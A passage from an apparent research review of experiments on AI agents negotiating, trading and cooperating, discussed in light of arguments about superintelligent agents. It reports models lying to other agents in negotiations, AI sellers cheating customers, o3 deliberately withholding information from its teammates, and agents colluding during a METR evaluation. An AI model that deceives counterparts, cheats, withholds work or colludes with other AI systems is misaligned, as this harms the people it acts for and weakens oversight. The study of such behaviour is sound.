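| Middle | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% | 2.93 |
| Least capable | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% | 2.75 |
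| Perfectly rational (theory) | 100% | 96.4% | – | 1.25 |

The shortfall was about 1 per cent for the most capable models and 9 per cent for the least capable. Most of the second figure came from two of the three models in the bottom group, GPT-4o-mini, which fell 15 per cent short, and Qwen2.5-14B, which fell 10 per cent short. They were the only two of the nine that aren't reasoning models, meaning models that work through a problem at length before answering. The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a reasoning model and fell only 1.3 per cent short.

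The capable models lost their advantage once the researchers accounted for delay. The researchers told each side that every extra round would shrink its profit by 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the test, and the most capable models took the most rounds. But AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, so delay would rarely reduce their profit this much in practice.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models with business school students who had taken a negotiation course. A recruiter and a job candidate negotiated over salary, start date, location and other terms, and both could gain by giving way on whatever mattered less to them. Each model played 20 times against a copy of itself, first without and then with added software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. The table shows the average share of the available gain for some of the models.

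| Negotiators | Alone | With planning software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| Students (23 pairs) | 87.4% | – |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The best models did better than the students, but the ranking doesn't simply follow general ability. Claude Opus 4.5 is a newer and stronger model than Grok-3-Mini, yet it scored ten points lower. Part of this gap may exist because the averages leave out negotiations without a verified agreement. Grok-3-Mini had four of these and Claude Opus 4.5 had one. If each counted as zero, Grok-3-Mini would average 72 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 76 per cent.

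The planning software helped weaker models most. With it, Grok-3 went from slightly below the students to the level of GPT-5. Some of the shortfall therefore came from models not keeping track of what the other side wanted, which greater intelligence should reduce.

Other tests are less favourable. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that better models did not negotiate better. The models tended to open with extreme offers and stick to fixed targets, whatever their bargaining position, while people adapted to the situation. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading models played the same multiplayer bargaining games, and the people and models earned similar totals.

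Current models also seem poor at learning about the other side as they negotiate. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tracked what 13 models believed about their counterparts. Over ten rounds, the leading models' beliefs did not become more accurate, and some became less accurate. Superintelligent agents would have to do far better to work out each other's private information from behaviour alone.

How well agents negotiate depends on their instructions as well as on the model they use. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then took part in 180,098 negotiations. Agents told to be warm and friendly created more joint value, mainly because they reached more deals. Agents told to be dominant took a larger share of the value in the deals they made but failed to reach a deal more often. A person who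 wants the largest possible share may therefore choose an agent that reduces the joint gain.

### Who gets the gain when one model is stronger

Liang and Xu also had GPT-5.2 negotiate with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The mixed pairs realised 96.8 per cent of the available gain, about the same as pairs of identical models, but GPT-5.2 took the larger share. It kept 65 per cent of the gain when it was the seller, while GPT-5-mini kept only 48 per cent when it sold to GPT-5.2.

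Across developers, capability predicted results less well. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, kept only 27 per cent of the gain when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. Its sales also realised only 92 to 94 per cent of the available gain, compared with more than 98 per cent when it was the buyer.

In an earlier experiment, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had agents haggle over the prices of real products, such as cars and electronic devices. It treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared it with three weaker ones. When the buyer was strong, weak sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less than a strong seller would have. When the seller was strong, weak buyers paid only 1 to 2 per cent more than a strong buyer would have. These figures cover only products that every pairing traded, so they show how the models divided the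 gains from trade but not how often they failed to make a trade that would have benefited both.

The weak models also made deals they should have refused. The smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with under 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. This makes the number of completed deals a misleading measure of success. In some tests the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so walking away was the efficient outcome.

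People have negotiated fairly well against AI agents in some settings. In *PieArena*, GPT-5 took 60 per cent of the gain when it haggled with students over the price of a property. In a second job negotiation, students who had just received extra coaching took 54 per cent against GPT-5 with the planning software, a share not significantly different from half. So far, people's disadvantage against AI agents has been much smaller than the one Soares and Yudkowsky expect against a superintelligence.

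In the same study, Gemini 3 Pro lied to other models about 40 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 about 34 per cent and Grok-4 about 11 per cent. Lying was associated with a slightly larger share. A model that always lied would be expected to get about 3 percentage points more than an opponent that never did. Several models lied more when price was the only issue, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. The rate for one of them, o4-mini-high, rose from 6 to 47 per cent. This fits the earlier argument that agents need ways to prove what they say.

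### Markets of agents

Many agents may soon trade with one another at the same time. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates such a market, in which agents acting for customers and businesses find each other, negotiate and make purchases. Researchers can use it to measure how much customers gain and how easily others can manipulate their agents.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested a market in which only the seller knows what the customer needs, as when a garage tells a driver which repairs to pay for. The seller can provide too little or charge for work it hasn't done. In earlier versions of this experiment with people, the market became much more efficient when customers could verify what they had received. With AI agents, verification brought no consistent improvement. The sellers' goals mattered most, and markets were by far the most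 efficient when sellers' instructions gave them some concern for others. Depending on its goal, an AI seller cheated either almost always or almost never, while people fell in between.

A developer who controls all the agents in a market could therefore make the market more efficient by changing their goals. That option isn't available to superintelligent agents that already have conflicting goals and can't change each other's.

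Most of these tests use imaginary goods, but in Anthropic's Project Deal, which Liang and Xu describe, agents running on the company's Claude models traded employees' real belongings without human approval at each step. More capable agents sold for more and bought for less. This again shows how the agents divided the gain, but doesn't show whether more capable agents found more trades that helped both sides.

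### Public goods and shared resources

Early results from groups of AI agents suggested that more capable models would be better at sharing. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of shared resources such as a fishery. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the set-up, in which five copies of one model each decide how much to take and can talk to each other. Only the most powerful models ever kept the resource from running out, and the best did so less than 54 per cent of the time. Communication between agents was key to their success, as it is in Ostrom's experiments with people.

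Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) both found the opposite trend, with reasoning models contributing less to public goods than simpler ones. Longer reasoning makes a model more likely to work out that it can gain more by free riding.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that defection is no longer limited to reasoning models. It tested six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and told each model to maximise its own points. When the models played a game only once, all the newer ones nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, often cooperated.

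The researchers then gave the agents different ways to sustain cooperation. In one condition, a mediator would play for any agent that handed over its decision, and its moves could depend on which other agents had done the same. In another, agents could sign contracts that set payments based on what each agent did. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation they achieved. The last column gives the results of a simulation in which models with higher scores became more common.

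| Condition | Mixed group of models | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no help | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with partners' past moves visible | 32% | – |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

This is the clearest experimental support for making premise 3 central to the argument. Selection for high scores removed what little cooperation there was when agents had no way to hold each other to a deal, but brought the population almost to the frontier when they had one. GPT-4o, the model most willing to cooperate without help, did worst when there was a mediator. It earned 24 per cent of the gain from cooperation, while the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each earned over 85 per cent, partly because GPT-4o sometimes identified the best move and then chose at random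 to stay unpredictable.

More information about partners didn't always help. Agents realised 23 per cent of the gain, down from 32, when they could also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved, although in theory this longer record makes cooperation easier to sustain.

Newer models can also miss an outcome that is best for everyone. The researchers included a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. GPT-5.2, a fairly capable model, regularly failed to choose the stag, although Clifton and colleagues think capable agents are unlikely to settle on a worse equilibrium like this.

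Training can matter more than capability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from all developers played purely competitive games roughly as theory predicts. In games of cooperation, Anthropic's four leading models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so 1.5 to 6.3 per cent of the time. Which company developed a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, its generation or whether it could reason. The instruction to maximise points may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected so consistently in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment.

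A model can cooperate often and still be bad at finding the frontier. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game about preventing a shared disaster. For example, six players might have 40 units each and face some chance of losing everything they keep unless the group contributes 120 in total. If everyone contributes a fair share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, each keeps 36 on average, so contributing makes everyone worse off. Contributing benefits the group only when the chance is above 50 per cent.

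In the experiment, most models contributed roughly their fair share whatever the risk, even when there was none. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered stopped most contributions at zero risk. But only one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed little when the risk was low and its fair share when the risk was high. The others seemed to contribute their share out of habit, but contributing is efficient only when the risk is high.

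Habits may also explain some results in *The Memory Curse* (2026), in which models played a Prisoner's Dilemma while remembering different numbers of past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it remembered one round but only 25 per cent when it remembered 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B and the much smaller Mistral-7B cooperated every time in both conditions, so size alone can't account for the difference.

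### Teams that share a goal

Hanson argues that agents with the same goal can still coordinate badly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether AI agents help each other when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. They could send information without penalty, and their instructions told them to maximise the group's revenue.

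Simple software that always asked for what it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65 per cent. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Across the eight models tested, general ability had almost no relationship to success.

To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered all requests, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it knew what to ask for and how to finish tasks. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached only 15 per cent. The agents' written reasoning suggests that much of the withholding was deliberate. A small bonus for sharing information made the models that had withheld it much more cooperative.

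This supports Hanson less than it first appears to. If the o3 agents had wanted what they were instructed to want, they would have had no reason to withhold anything. The experiment may mainly show that giving agents the same instruction doesn't give them a common goal. That would also be a problem for a developer who expects a thousand copies of one AI to work as a single team.

Agents can also cooperate when people don't want them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many agents had worked together in an evaluation, some of them to their own disadvantage.

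### Agents that read each other's programs

Language models might make the readable programs discussed earlier easier to use. FairBot has to find a formal proof about another program, which is rarely possible for ordinary code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing opponents' code was so unreliable that the best-placed programs ignored that code.

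Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had leading models write programs that could read each other's code before choosing a move. Some of the programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff and some used deception. The study also tested how well models could predict what such programs would do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) credits it with first showing that a language model can act as an approximate interpreter of another agent's program. A model can judge a program approximately even when no one can prove anything about it, but a deceptive author can try to write code that the model will misjudge.

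In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in prose instead of code, and a language model reads them and decides what each player does. The model can recognise that two strategies both call for cooperating with similar strategies, even if their wording differs. This avoids the fragility of programs that cooperate only with exact copies. However, the game makes each player follow the strategy it has shown, and real agents might not.

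### Why superintelligent agents might behave differently

Many of these tests pair a model with copies of itself. Copies may agree easily just because they share assumptions about fairness that independent agents might not share. When every player is the same model, it is also hard to tell whether each one is responding to the situation or following a fixed rule. Liang and Xu's tests with models from rival developers are therefore especially useful. All 1,440 negotiations between the top models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba ended in a deal, and every pair of models realised at least 95 per cent of the available gain.

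Even models from different developers have learned from similar human writing, and may have picked up human ideas of fairness from it. In Liang and Xu's main test, when delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, buyers got 40 per cent of the gain instead of the roughly 13 per cent predicted by theory. When delay hurt the seller much more, buyers got 71 per cent instead of the predicted 91. If both sides lean towards an equal split, their demands are less likely to clash. Superintelligent agents that had learned mainly by trial and error, or had reasoned about these habits and dropped them, might lose this advantage.

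The stakes are also artificial, since in most tests the agents negotiate for points and cannot seize what the other side has. The negotiation tests gave agents no reliable way to lock themselves into a demand before hearing the other side's, so they provide almost no evidence about commitment races, which may be the most serious obstacle for superintelligent agents.

The models are far from superintelligent, and most were released in 2025 or earlier. Liang and Xu's results bear on Soto's objection that agents get better at cheating as they get better at cooperating. As both negotiators became more capable, the shortfall fell from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. Over this range, the ability to find good deals grew faster than any ability to spoil them. But the experiment treated accepted deals as final, so neither agent could gain by breaking one.
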